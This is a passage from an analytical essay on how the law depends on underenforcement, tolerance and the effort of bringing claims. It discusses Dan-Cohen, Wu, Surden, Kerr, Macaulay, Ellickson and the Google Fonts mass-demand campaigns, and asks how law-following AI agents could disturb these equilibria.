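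Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, agrees that this gives prosecutors a huge amount of power but argues that Stuntz has misdiagnosed the problem. Huigens and Stuntz largely agree, however, that the text of a criminal code is a poor guide to what the state punishes. Stuntz warns that anyone who reads the codes to find out what conduct leads to prison "will be seriously misled". An AI agent that learned its duties mainly from statutes would make this mistake, treating as instructions to the public many provisions that, on Stuntz's account, legislators wrote to strengthen the prosecution's position. But prosecutors would have nothing to bargain with against an agent that never broke even these provisions.

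### One message for the public and another for the judge

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves are two distinct laws, since they address different people and command different acts. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, builds on this distinction. *Conduct rules* govern how the public should behave, and *decision rules* govern how officials should respond to that behaviour. Dan-Cohen argues that the decision rules judges follow can differ from the conduct rules, and sometimes should.

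He imagines a world in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, and lawmakers can speak to each room without the other hearing. He calls this *acoustic separation*. His example is duress, the defence that somebody committed a crime because of threats. If people know about the defence, some may give in to threats too easily. If no defence exists, courts must punish people for yielding to pressure that judges might not have resisted either. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could avoid this dilemma by telling the public never to commit the crime and telling judges to spare anyone who acted under duress.

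Real societies have no such rooms, but Dan-Cohen thinks they have partial separation, because some messages reach officials more reliably than they reach everyone else. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide, suggests that judges could use this by declaring in plain words that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excusing ignorant defendants in technical language about the mental element of the crime. Dan-Cohen offers his model as an interpretation of the law, not as a causal theory, and does not claim that lawmakers plan the separation, so the model supports the causal claim about lawmakers only weakly. He also says that identifying the practice does not mean endorsing it.

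When the public learns of a decision rule, the rule can change how people behave. Dan-Cohen calls this a *conduct side effect*. The police guidance to begin formal action at 35 mph is a decision rule, and the "pseudo speed limit" is its side effect.

Few people read case reports or police guidance, and partial separation depends on this human limit too. An AI agent can read all of it before setting off, and an AI henchman would then drive at 34. Even if agents obey the law themselves, the separation ends if millions of people ask them how fast they can drive without a penalty and get an accurate answer.

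A law-following agent has to decide which rules are addressed to it. If it treats the speed at which officers start writing tickets as permission to drive that fast, it weakens the limit just as leaking that threshold to the public would. If it considers only the posted limit, it will be stricter than nearly every human driver and the police themselves. Dan-Cohen's thought experiment suggests asking whether lawmakers would have announced a given rule in the public's room. They probably would not have announced a speeding threshold there.

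The test gives less comfortable results for duress. Suppose armed robbers hold a bank manager's family hostage and order the manager to have an AI agent open the vault. A human employee would very likely open it, and a court would probably excuse both the employee and the manager. The agent has no fear to excuse, and under the conduct rule it must refuse. Most designers would not want it to refuse while the family was in danger, so they would have to let it apply at least some of the leniency that Dan-Cohen's lawmakers would reserve for judges.

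### Copyright owners who watch and wait

Private right-holders also leave breaches alone. The Taper's *Bob Schwartz on The Demise Of Copyright Toleration* (2018) quotes the veteran copyright lawyer, who thinks copyright, and even law in general, "works largely due to toleration". The American law professor Tim Wu popularised the term *tolerated use* for copying that technically infringes copyright but that the owner puts up with.

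Wu's 2007 Slate article *Tolerated Use* describes a comic rock band called Guyz Nite, which made a music video entirely from clips of the *Die Hard* films. The legal department at 20th Century Fox had YouTube remove the video, but the marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back, and Fox invited the band to the premiere of the next film. Warner Bros. changed its mind more slowly. In 2001 its lawyers sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran Harry Potter fan sites, but by 2007 the organiser of a leading site was receiving invitations to premieres. The company still acted against erotic fan sites and large sellers of unauthorised merchandise.

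Landes and Posner's profit-seeking enforcer would have sued the fans. The film companies held back because, unlike that enforcer, they stood to gain free publicity from the infringement. Leniency can be profitable when the owner of a claim also benefits from some infringements.

In *Tolerated Use*, Wu (2008) calls the result an "opt-in" system. The law requires a copier to get permission first, but in practice the owner has to object afterwards. Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, asked Wu why anyone should accept a system that outlaws fan art and then tries to ignore the problem, when the obvious answer was to reform the law. Wu conceded that Lessig had a point, and blamed politics. Media companies are few and well organised, while fans are scattered and have no lobbyists, so Congress writes rules so broad that even the companies do not want to use them in full. On this account,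 tolerance makes up for bad law, and nothing suggests that a better statute would need tolerance.

YouTube has since shown what copyright owners do when detection takes almost no effort. Its Content ID system compares each upload with reference files from copyright owners. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the owner's settings determine whether the system blocks a matching video, runs advertisements on it or only tracks its audience. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported over 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Owners made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those claims came from 4,454 right-holders, an average of about 560,000 each, which is more than any legal department could have handled by hand.

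The owners chose to earn money from the video in more than 90% of the 2025 claims. In Cooter's terms, cheap detection turned a sanction into something like a price, which the uploader pays in lost advertising revenue. This is good evidence that near-certain detection need not lead to near-certain punishment, but that outcome depended on YouTube offering a profitable alternative to removal. Google's search engine gives owners no share of revenue from the pages they report, and automation there has increased removal requests from 250,000 a year fifteen years ago to over five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many of the reported addresses were not in Google's index. The two services are not strictly comparable, since the search requests are mainly about piracy, which owners have never tolerated.

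Content ID also leaves less room for copying that was always lawful. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) argues that automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some user content but may also place an undue burden on fair use. In 2025 uploaders disputed about 12.8 million claims, only 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. These figures do not show how many claims are wrong overall, because people with a strong case are more likely to object and many uploaders may not bother to object even when a claim is wrong. Uploaders can also win without anyone judging the video lawful. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers late 2023, explains that they win when the claimant withdraws the claim or fails to reply in time.

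By the end of 2024, YouTube's Content ID had brought copyright owners more than $12 billion in advertising revenue, much of it from material that people uploaded without permission. A law-following agent that waited for permission before posting a fan video would never trigger a match, so the owner wouldn't get to choose between blocking the video and profiting from it.

Wu's proposed remedy, a "copyright no action policy", would help here because an agent could rely on an owner's public promise not to pursue certain uses, whereas it cannot rely on silence. The problem is easier to fix for copyright than for speeding, since an owner can make copying lawful by licensing it, but a police officer who lets a speeding driver go does not make the speeding lawful.

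### Excuses that are part of the law

A lawyer might object that much of this leniency is itself law. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover the arrest. The Court cited, as one example, a medieval Bolognese law against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. Courts still sometimes reject a literal reading because its result would be absurd, so an agent that ignored this practice would be misreading the law.

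The necessity provision of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for state legislatures, justifies an otherwise criminal act that avoids a greater harm, unless the legislature has plainly ruled out the defence. Another section requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did too little harm to deserve a conviction or fell within a "customary license or tolerance". New Jersey and Pennsylvania are among the few states that adopted versions of the dismissal provision.

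Under these doctrines, a law-following agent need not let somebody bleed to death because of an ordinance about blood. But the doctrines would not excuse most of the conduct that officials now tolerate. English courts excuse some driving offences when the driver reasonably feared death or serious injury, but neither a blood biker doing 34 mph on a routine delivery nor an ordinary driver doing 33 could claim such a fear. The most common breaches that officials tolerate are illegal on the most competent reading of the law.

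The section on trivial breaches is also addressed to "the court", so in Dan-Cohen's terms it looks like a decision rule. Dan-Cohen analyses even necessity as a rule for judges alone, although many lawyers hold that a person who acts out of necessity does the right thing. If Dan-Cohen is right, an agent that planned its actions around these defences would be relying on rules that were not meant for it. His view seems less convincing for necessity than for duress, since lawmakers would presumably want the surgeon in Bologna to know that he may operate.

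Applying the doctrines also requires judging which harm is greater and how small a breach must be to be trivial. Experiments with language models as judges suggest that some models lean towards formal readings. An agent that interpreted the exceptions generously, though, could excuse nearly anything its principal wanted. Designers who worry about this will tend to prefer the stricter reading, so the legal exceptions may help agents less than they help people.

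### Who gets the leniency

The drone example assumed that rangers spare the harmless flights and stop the dangerous ones. Real officials often choose cases on worse grounds. In "Underenforcement" (2006), the American law professor Alexandra Natapoff argues that weak enforcement can be a form of official neglect. Police may give residents of a poor neighbourhood little help after violent crimes, yet stop them often for drugs and minor offences. In the city's parks, this would mean rangers who ignored dangerous flights in the poorer districts and fined teenagers there for harmless ones.

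Broad rules make such abuse easier because when nearly everyone is in breach, an official can find grounds to penalise almost anyone. Thomas (2024), in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, cites the US Justice Department's investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, which found that police enforced jaywalking rules disproportionately against Black residents. Landes and Posner had already mentioned tax officials who were harder on the governing party's opponents. They acknowledged that enforcing the law against everyone would end such favouritism. This is probably the best argument against relying on discretion. Obedient agents have a similar advantage because they refuse the same acts for every client.

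Thomas nevertheless argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws maximally, meaning at a very high rate and with far more resources than it spends today. Stronger reasons can override this duty. Thomas argues that maximal enforcement would waste money, oppress people through surveillance, weaken their own reasons for obeying, slow moral change, deepen inequality and treat citizens as potential criminals. Thomas answers the case for uniform enforcement by arguing that the extra effort would deepen inequality because it would fall mostly on people who are already easy to catch. Senior executives can hide behind complex organisations and pay for long legal battles.

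Cheap AI enforcement would weaken the argument about money and might help investigators trace decisions inside a large company, but it would strengthen the argument about surveillance. Thomas gives the example of Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that used data analysis to choose its targets and contacted some of them, directly or through family and friends, more than thirty times a week.

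Thomas answers the suggestion that the real problem is too many laws by comparing two imaginary societies. Core City has only a few laws against serious wrongs, such as murder and robbery, and enforces them maximally. Broad Society has many overlapping laws, some perhaps superfluous, and enforces them selectively. Thomas prefers Broad Society because it can condemn domestic violence as a distinct crime instead of treating it as one more assault, and it can apply old laws to new problems. Core City could still be as intrusive as any police state in pursuing its few crimes.

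This almost amounts to a defence of the claim that law works well only because of underenforcement. But Thomas admits that the arguments are much weaker for premeditated murder, and that some people might reasonably combine Core City's short list of laws with Broad Society's restraint. The duty also gives little guidance in individual cases. Thomas finds it hard to imagine an official citing it to spare a particular offender, and suggests it may be more useful for designing institutions.

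It also binds only the state, and Thomas's objections to surveillance and to insulting citizens hardly apply to a company that builds obedient agents. But Broad Society's advantages depend on officials choosing which of its many laws to apply, and Thomas warns that applying them all at once would eliminate those advantages. An agent that obeyed every one of these laws would take the advantages away from its own user, even if the state never brought a case.

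## Effort, delay and social ties as limits on using the law

Many breaches of the law never reach an official who could choose to overlook them, because somebody first has to find out what happened, collect the records, write to the other side and perhaps fall out with a neighbour or supplier. These burdens limit how often people use the law against each other and how much the state can learn about any one person. AI agents can do much of this work for almost nothing, which changes how the law operates even if every right and duty stays the same.

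### Protection that nobody enacted

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) explains in general terms how practical burdens can protect people in place of a rule. It builds on the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's idea that law restrains people alongside prices, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. Each of these works by making some conduct more burdensome. A fence is an *explicit structural constraint*, because somebody built it to keep people out. A *latent structural constraint* is a burden that nobody designed but that still makes some conduct too difficult to carry out on a large scale.

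In Surden's simplest example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because onlookers can't see through it from a distance, so no legislature has had to forbid them to look. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld defined a person's legal right by the duty it places on others, such as a duty to keep off the person's land. If practical difficulty holds others back as reliably as a legal duty would, Surden reasons, the person is in much the same position as somebody with a legal right. Surden calls this kind of protection a "constraint-right".

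A statute protects an interest until a legislature repeals it, usually after some argument, whereas a latent constraint disappears once a cheap enough device comes on the market. The loss can go unnoticed because nobody wrote the protected interest down. Surden therefore advises policymakers to look for such interests before a technology spreads, and to ask whether they would have protected each one by law if a latent constraint had not already done so.

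Surden does not recommend restoring the old obstacles. A structural constraint, like a speed limit, is overinclusive, because the difficulty of searching old records stops historians as well as stalkers. A new law could forbid the stalking and still let historians search. Where such a law is possible, the old difficulty, like much official tolerance, was only a substitute for a better-drafted law.

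Surden writes that society "relies" on latent constraints but adds that policymakers often fail to see them, which complicates the causal claim about lawmakers. Legislators who never imagined a device for looking into bags cannot have deliberately counted on its absence, but they might still have written a different privacy statute if such devices had been common.

### What judges did when searching became cheap

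The US Supreme Court recognised a protection of this kind in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of what such a record contains is public at some courthouse or police station, but the FBI had compiled summaries on more than 24 million people. The Court held that the man had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records and that the FBI could withhold the summary. The individual entries were private in practice because a journalist would have had to travel around the country to find them.

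The Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug trafficker's car and followed it for 28 days. The majority decided the case on the narrow ground that officers had physically intruded on the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, focused instead on what the tracking revealed. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car around the clock for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

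In a 2014 article, the privacy researchers Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated how much cheaper tracking had become. They put covert pursuit by car at $275 an hour, or about $185,000 over 28 days, and GPS tracking for the same period at about $240. A police chief who relies on car pursuit has to choose very carefully whom to follow, but with GPS, deliberating over whom to track may cost more than tracking everyone under consideration.

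*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) took Alito's reasoning further. Investigators of a series of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's records, containing 12,898 location points, from his mobile phone companies. Earlier cases had allowed the police to obtain many business records without a warrant, but the Court ruled by five votes to four that they needed one here, partly because phone tracking was so easy and cheap compared with older methods. The ruling replaced a practical obstacle with a legal one, much as Surden had suggested policymakers should do.

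The American law professor Orin Kerr had already argued, in a 2011 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that judges have long worked this way under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. He calls it *equilibrium-adjustment*. Courts tighten the rules when new technology makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, and loosen them when it helps criminals, to restore the earlier balance of power. In the 1920s, for example, the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant because a suspect could drive the evidence away.

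Kerr's theory implies that judges treat how hard it was to investigate people in some earlier period as roughly right. That difficulty was an accident of technology, and it protected robbers and traffickers as well as everyone else. Kerr answers that judges can't easily calculate the ideal balance, so keeping a familiar one is a sensible way to deal with change. But the adjustment can take decades: the Supreme Court held in 1928 that tapping a telephone line was not a search, and did not reverse itself until 1967. The Fourth Amendment also doesn't apply to a private company, or to an ordinary person whose AI agent collects public records about an ex-partner overnight.

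Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue for deliberately keeping some of the old difficulty of enforcing the law. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and say that an agency that automates one of these should preserve inefficiency in the others. In an earlier experiment, they found that software sampling a car's speed continuously could issue over 500 tickets to a typical driver in one hour of commuting, on a route with at most two police cars. The exact number depends on how often a program may ticket the same stretch of speeding, but it indicates how much the scarcity of police cars had protected the driver from tickets.

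Hartzog and colleagues' methods, which do quite different things, include having people approve each penalty, letting the public use some countermeasures against surveillance, and legal brakes such as the authorisation police need before a wiretap. An officer who reviews each ticket can cancel the one issued to a driver rushing a patient to hospital, whereas a limit of fifty tickets a day would spare anyone who sped after the fiftieth, whatever the reason. Most of the value that Hartzog and colleagues find in inefficiency seems to come from human judgement, which happens to be slow. They also say that lawmakers likely assumed enforcement would take a lot of resources, which is reasonable but is an inference about what lawmakers had in mind.

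They also point out that automation can save time for only one side. If a machine issues penalties instantly, the person who receives one still has to write the appeal after work. An AI agent that wrote appeals would restore some balance, but it would also create more cases for whoever has to decide them.

### Suppliers and neighbours who do not sue

People can also hold back from making a claim because it would end a relationship. In 1963 the American law professor Stewart Macaulay published a study of how businesses in Wisconsin used contracts, based on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He found that many of the businesses planned their exchanges only loosely and seldom used legal sanctions when something went wrong. Buyers and sellers often sent each other forms with conflicting terms on the back and went ahead anyway. When one manufacturer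 checked its orders from the mid-1950s, it found no legal agreement on terms in roughly 60% to 75% of them.

Many of the businessmen in Macaulay's study thought a buyer could cancel an order by paying the seller's expenses so far, although lawyers would call this a breach of contract and say the buyer also owed the seller's lost profit. One businessman described handling disputes by telephone and said "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. Firms paid more attention to their legal position when a great deal of money was at stake or the relationship was ending anyway. Macaulay called the study preliminary, and he did not choose the companies at random.

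The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found something similar among ranchers in Shasta County, California (*Order without Law*, 1991). In the parts of the county designated "open range", cattle owners were generally not liable for damage when their animals strayed onto unfenced land, but elsewhere they were. The economist Ronald Coase had used straying cattle to illustrate how neighbours might bargain once they know who is liable, so Ellickson interviewed landowners, officials and insurance adjusters to see whether the ranchers did so. The ranchers mostly ignored the legal distinction, and many misunderstood it. Nearly everyone accepted that a good neighbour controls his animals and makes up for the damage, whatever the law says. People put up with small losses, kept rough mental accounts of favours and gossiped about anyone who fell too far behind. If gossip failed, they might threaten to harm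 the animal, but they very rarely sued.

A tireless AI agent would remove the effort of claiming, but not necessarily this reluctance. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its suppliers, and one supplier delivers three days late every month. The agent can detect each delay and claim the compensation the contract allows. If the company told it only to recover what suppliers owe, it will probably do so, and the supplier may start invoking clauses in its own favour. If the company also told it to keep good suppliers, the agent has the same reason for patience as Macaulay's businessmen. But it would need to know about favours that may not be in any record, such as the time the supplier opened its warehouse on a Sunday.

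Automatic claims might also stop giving offence. A supplier takes offence at a lawyer's letter partly because somebody chose to send it, but a monthly deduction calculated by software might seem no more hostile than a bank charge. Macaulay and Ellickson studied people who expected to meet again, but a website and a passing visitor, or an airline and a passenger, have hardly any tie, and it is mostly the effort involved that holds claims back.

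### Courts that need most people not to insist

American criminal courts depend heavily on defendants giving up their right to a trial. In the year to September 2024, federal courts sentenced 61,678 people, and about 97% of them had pleaded guilty, according to the US Sentencing Commission. The figures leave out defendants who were acquitted or whose cases prosecutors dropped, but trials are rare by any measure. If the share pleading guilty fell from 97% to 94%, the number of convictions after trial would double. Chief Justice Warren Burger warned in 1970 that a fall in guilty pleas from 90% to 80% would require twice as many judges, courtrooms and other resources.

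The lawyer and writer Michelle Alexander argued in the *New York Times* in 2012 that if large numbers of defendants refused to plead guilty, they could bring the criminal justice system to a halt, but that each of them would be taking a terrible risk, because sentences after trial are usually much longer. Fear of a longer sentence restrains defendants more than the work of preparing a defence does, so cheap legal software would not by itself lead to many more trials, though software that helped defendants act together might. The Harvard law professor Andrew Crespo has since explored how defendants could form a kind of union to bargain with prosecutors.

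When more people use a right than the courts can handle, a legislature can pay for more courts or narrow the right. In England and Wales, the Crown Court had nearly 80,000 cases waiting at the end of September 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI. That December, the government proposed that judges try many cases without a jury if they were likely to lead to a sentence of three years or less.

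Companies have made similar calculations about their customers and workers. Many American firms require people to settle disputes one by one in private arbitration and to give up class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected. Few people will arbitrate alone over a small sum. But in 2019, lawyers for couriers at the delivery company DoorDash filed thousands of individual demands. The arbitration body charged the company $1,900 per case, and DoorDash refused to pay. In February 2020 the federal judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant it would owe more than $9.5 million in fees before any claim was decided. He said that DoorDash "never expected that so many would actually seek arbitration".

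Alsup's remark is better evidence for the causal claim than most of what exists about legislatures, because DoorDash wrote the clause and tried to get out of it as soon as people used it in large numbers. But the remark is a judge's inference about the company's expectations rather than a record of them. It also concerns a contract, which one firm can draft to suit itself far more easily than a parliament can draft a statute.

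### A hundred thousand letters about fonts

A dispute over web fonts provides the fullest evidence of what happens when legal claims become easy to make. Google Fonts is a free catalogue of more than 1,500 fonts for websites. Unless a site's owner changes a setting, a visitor's browser fetches the fonts from Google's servers, which gives Google the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The owner can avoid this by storing the fonts on the site's own server. KPMG Law explains that on 20 January 2022 the Munich Regional Court found that sending the address to Google without consent violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The court awarded the visitor €100 and, according to WP Tavern's *German Court Fines Website Owner for Violating the GDPR*, threatened the owner with a fine of €250,000 for each further infringement.

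A €100 claim is too small to interest most lawyers, and a visitor would have to inspect a page's code to discover the breach. In Austria, one lawyer with one client overcame both obstacles with software that searched for sites using Google Fonts. Letters went out in one wave in July 2022 and two in August. Recipients included pharmacies, doctors and newspapers, according to WKO's *Schadenersatzforderung wegen Google Fonts* (2022), a briefing by the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. Each letter demanded €100 in damages and €90 in legal fees. Each also requested details of the personal data the business held about the client, as EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022) notes, and answering that request could take longer than paying. Pressefeuer's *Rechtsmissbrauch bei Google Fonts gestoppt* reports that more than 10,000 businesses were affected.

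*VI ZR 258/24* (2025), an order from Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, describes a separate, larger campaign. A man ran a web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, on his laptop to find sites that loaded fonts from Google. A second program then visited each site in his name, so that his IP address went to Google and he had a grievance. His lawyer wrote to the site's owner, mentioned that German courts had awarded up to €2,500 for various data protection breaches, and offered to drop the matter for €170. The two men sent more than 100,000 such letters.

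Berlin prosecutors, who investigated the campaign, said in December 2022 that about 2,000 recipients had paid. That would be at most 2% of the letters and about €340,000 in total, or no more than €3.40 per letter sent. A lawyer who spent even ten minutes finding each breach and drafting each demand would have lost money. The campaign could make a profit only because software had reduced the work to almost nothing. Landes and Posner expected private enforcers in that situation to pursue every profitable breach.

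Austrian website owners responded quickly to the letters. *Automated Private Enforcement* (Merane and Stremitzer, 2025) followed 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries for two years. It used a *difference-in-differences* method, comparing the change in Austria with the change over the same period in countries without the letters, to exclude any general European trend away from Google's servers. Within three months, the campaign reduced the share of Austrian sites loading fonts from Google by 22.7 percentage points. This was a reduction of nearly 50%, so a little under half of the sites must have loaded fonts from Google before. If news of the letters also worried website owners in the other countries, the true effect was larger.

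Many of these owners never received a letter. Max Planck Law's *Automated Private Enforcement*, a summary of the research, reports that the demands deterred both people who received them (specific deterrence) and people who only heard about them (general deterrence). It warns that underenforced rules can become overenforced once a legal threat costs almost nothing.

This was not obviously a bad result for privacy policy. Storing the fonts locally is a small burden on a site, and a German regulator recommended it at the time, as Clark (2022) reported in *German Google Fonts data-transfer claims spiral out of control*. One lawyer achieved this result in a summer, when public authorities had not. But the letters frightened thousands of small businesses over a very slight harm, and the German campaign created even that harm by using a program to visit the sites.

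The businesses also complied before anyone had established that they had broken the law. The website owner in the German case paid the €170, read about the campaign in the news and sued to get the money back. A local court ordered the sender to return €70. On appeal, the Hanover Regional Court ordered the sender and his lawyer to pay the owner the full €170 for deliberately causing harm in an immoral way. It held that the owner had not broken the GDPR, since Google had no realistic means of connecting the address to a person. It also held that someone who provokes a breach in order to claim for it deserves no protection.

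The Bundesgerichtshof doubted parts of this reasoning. On 28 August 2025 it suspended the case and referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as Case C-654/25, according to PPC Land's *German court asks EU to clarify IP address data protection rules*. It asked whether an IP address is personal data whenever some third party, such as the visitor's internet provider, could identify the person behind it. It also asked whether people can suffer damage from a breach they provoked on purpose, and whether it matters if they provoked breaches automatically and in large numbers. If people can suffer such damage, it asked whether a court may still reject the claim as an abuse of rights, and whether it may do so only when money was the sole motive. Motive matters here because the Hanover court could not rule out that the sender also wanted to draw attention to privacy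 problems, as heise online's *Google Fonts Warning Wave* explains.

In an earlier ruling, *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be compensable damage, without any misuse of the data or other noticeable consequence. The ruling is generous to victims of data leaks, most of whom could never prove what the leak did to them. It also made the questions more pressing, because a program can now produce compensable events at very high speed unless some other rule stops it.

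A Vienna civil court decided on 13 January 2026 that systematic demands sent to make a profit are an abuse of rights and give the sender no claim to damages. The Economic Chamber had paid for the case on behalf of a member business, and an appeal was still possible. The ruling came three and a half years after the first letters, long after the campaign had had its effect.

### What language models have added so far

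The fonts campaigns needed software written for one kind of breach, whereas a language model can draft a legal demand about nearly anything for people who have neither a lawyer nor such software.

Researchers can measure this most easily in written complaints. In a 2025 paper, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that forwards consumers' complaints to banks and credit companies. They estimated from word patterns that a language model had helped to write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The method works on large collections of text and cannot show whether a particular person used AI. The bureau received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Most concerned credit reports, about which commercial "credit repair" firms also send complaints in bulk, so it would be wrong to attribute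 the whole increase to chatbots.

The help appears to work. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the same agency and found that companies were more likely to offer relief when the text looked AI-assisted. People who use chatbots may differ from other complainants in ways the researchers could not observe, but experiments with rewritten complaints also suggested that the help works. If the finding is right, companies had been rewarding people for writing well, which has little to do with whether a bank overcharged them. The advantage may fade once nearly every complaint is well written, and staff who used to treat a careful letter as a sign of a serious grievance will need another way to identify one.

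AI use in the courts is mostly noticed when it goes wrong. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which judges dealt with invented citations or similar errors from AI tools. By the end of 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions, and people without lawyers were responsible for the errors in a large share of them. The database cannot show how many people used AI competently, because judges have no reason to mention correct citations. Official counts of lawsuits have a similar weakness, because courts record who filed a claim but seldom how that person wrote it.

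Requests for information are especially easy to make compared with the work of answering them. European law entitles people to ask any organisation for the data it holds about them, normally for free. A chatbot can write the request in seconds, while a small company may have to search years of email to answer it. In the United States, federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests under the Freedom of Information Act in the 2024 fiscal year, about 25% more than the year before. Many came from people who wanted their own immigration files, so this increase is also poor evidence of AI's effect.

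Automated demands have a longer history in copyright. *Privacy and Legal Automation* studied how copyright owners' automated removal notices affect their recipients, using surveys and an analysis of 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received notices. It found evidence that the notices discouraged people from a range of online activities. Threats that are easy to send can therefore suppress lawful as well as unlawful conduct, particularly when recipients have no easy way to find out whether their conduct is lawful.

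### People with good claims who stay at home

The difficulty of making a claim also hurts people the law is supposed to help. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a $600 deposit may lose less by dropping the claim than by pursuing it, even with an excellent case. In a 2022 study, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. They had sought help for only about a quarter of those problems.

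The difficulty also falls unequally on the two sides. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", who deal with the courts once or twice in their lives. A repeat player can spread the cost of forms, lawyers and expertise over thousands of cases, so companies with enough volume have been able to bring claims cheaply for decades. American debt collectors already file lawsuits in bulk. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with available data, more than 70% of these suits ended in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never responded. If an AI agent drafted a reply for each defendant, the courts would be busier and quite possibly fairer.

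Making the law difficult to use can deter strong claims as well as weak ones, though a defender of the old difficulty might say that people make an effort only when they have a real grievance. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a case to an employment tribunal, which had been free, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly discouraged weak cases, the remaining claims should have succeeded more often, but they did not. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented people from enforcing their rights. Many workers had been claiming modest sums, or no money at all, so paying the fee made little sense even when they had a good case.

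This experience concerns money, and barriers of time or trouble might select cases differently. But waiting is easier for a retired person than for a single parent with two jobs, so there is little reason to think that effort sorts claims by merit much better than money does. This considerably weakens the claim that such barriers are valuable where private rights are concerned. Underclaiming keeps the courts manageable, but largely because poor and busy people don't bring their claims.

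### Putting a price on volume

Legislatures have dealt before with claimants who had plenty of time. American prisoners used to pay almost nothing to sue, and in the early 1990s they filed tens of thousands of federal lawsuits a year. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 made even poor prisoners pay the filing fee in instalments, required prisoners to use the prison's own complaints procedure first, and restricted those who had already had three suits dismissed as frivolous or otherwise without legal merit. The law professor Margo Schlanger found that filings fell by over 40% between 1995 and 2001, while the number of prisoners grew. As in the British tribunals, the share of successful cases did not rise afterwards.

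Other measures are aimed more narrowly at claims made in bulk. Since 2015 California has charged people who file large numbers of lawsuits about disabled access to buildings an extra $1,000 per case, while someone who files one pays only the ordinary fee. In Germany, where lawyers have long made a business of warning letters, the legislature has limited the fees that copyright lawyers can recover for a first warning to a private person. A 2020 reform also stopped competitors from charging small firms for warnings about data protection, but it did not help the website owners, because their letters came from a supposed visitor, not a competitor. After the DoorDash case and others like it, American arbitration bodies changed their fees for mass filings so that a company no longer owes the full fee for every case at the start.

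Judges can also look at a claimant's purpose, as the Vienna court did. The CJEU's *Rechtssache C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked less than two weeks later for the data it held about him, and demanded €1,000 when the optician refused. The CJEU accepted that a business can treat even a first request as excessive if it proves that the person made it with an abusive aim, such as creating a claim for damages. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed writing a similar limit into the GDPR. Tests of purpose don't restrict honest claimants, but gathering evidence of purpose takes work, and a small optician will often find it cheaper to pay the claimant.

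A modest charge per claim needs no such inquiry. The German fonts campaign brought in at most about €3.40 a letter, so a charge of €5 a letter would have cost the senders over €500,000 against takings of roughly €340,000. A visitor with a single honest claim for €170 would hardly notice it. The charge would discourage only claims that are worth almost nothing on average, unlike the British tribunal fees, which were often as large as the sum in dispute. It would also apply to an agent that obeyed the law perfectly, which matters because sending a valid demand is lawful however many the agent sends. But the charge would be hard to impose in practice, because the fonts letters never passed through a court. Their senders relied on people paying before a judge saw the claim, and no public office is in a position to charge for a private letter.

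## Gaps that stay harmless because few people can use them

An AI agent can obey the law and still do damage by using gaps that the law's drafters never intended. Tax codes, licensing schemes and customs rules all contain such gaps. Some cause little harm because only a few specialists can find them. Others, such as an exemption for small users, are easy to see but cause little harm because few people use them fully. A law-abiding AI with superhuman abilities could find many of the hidden gaps, and millions of AI agents with ordinary abilities could use the visible ones heavily enough to cause harm.

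### Why loopholes are hard to find and hard to close

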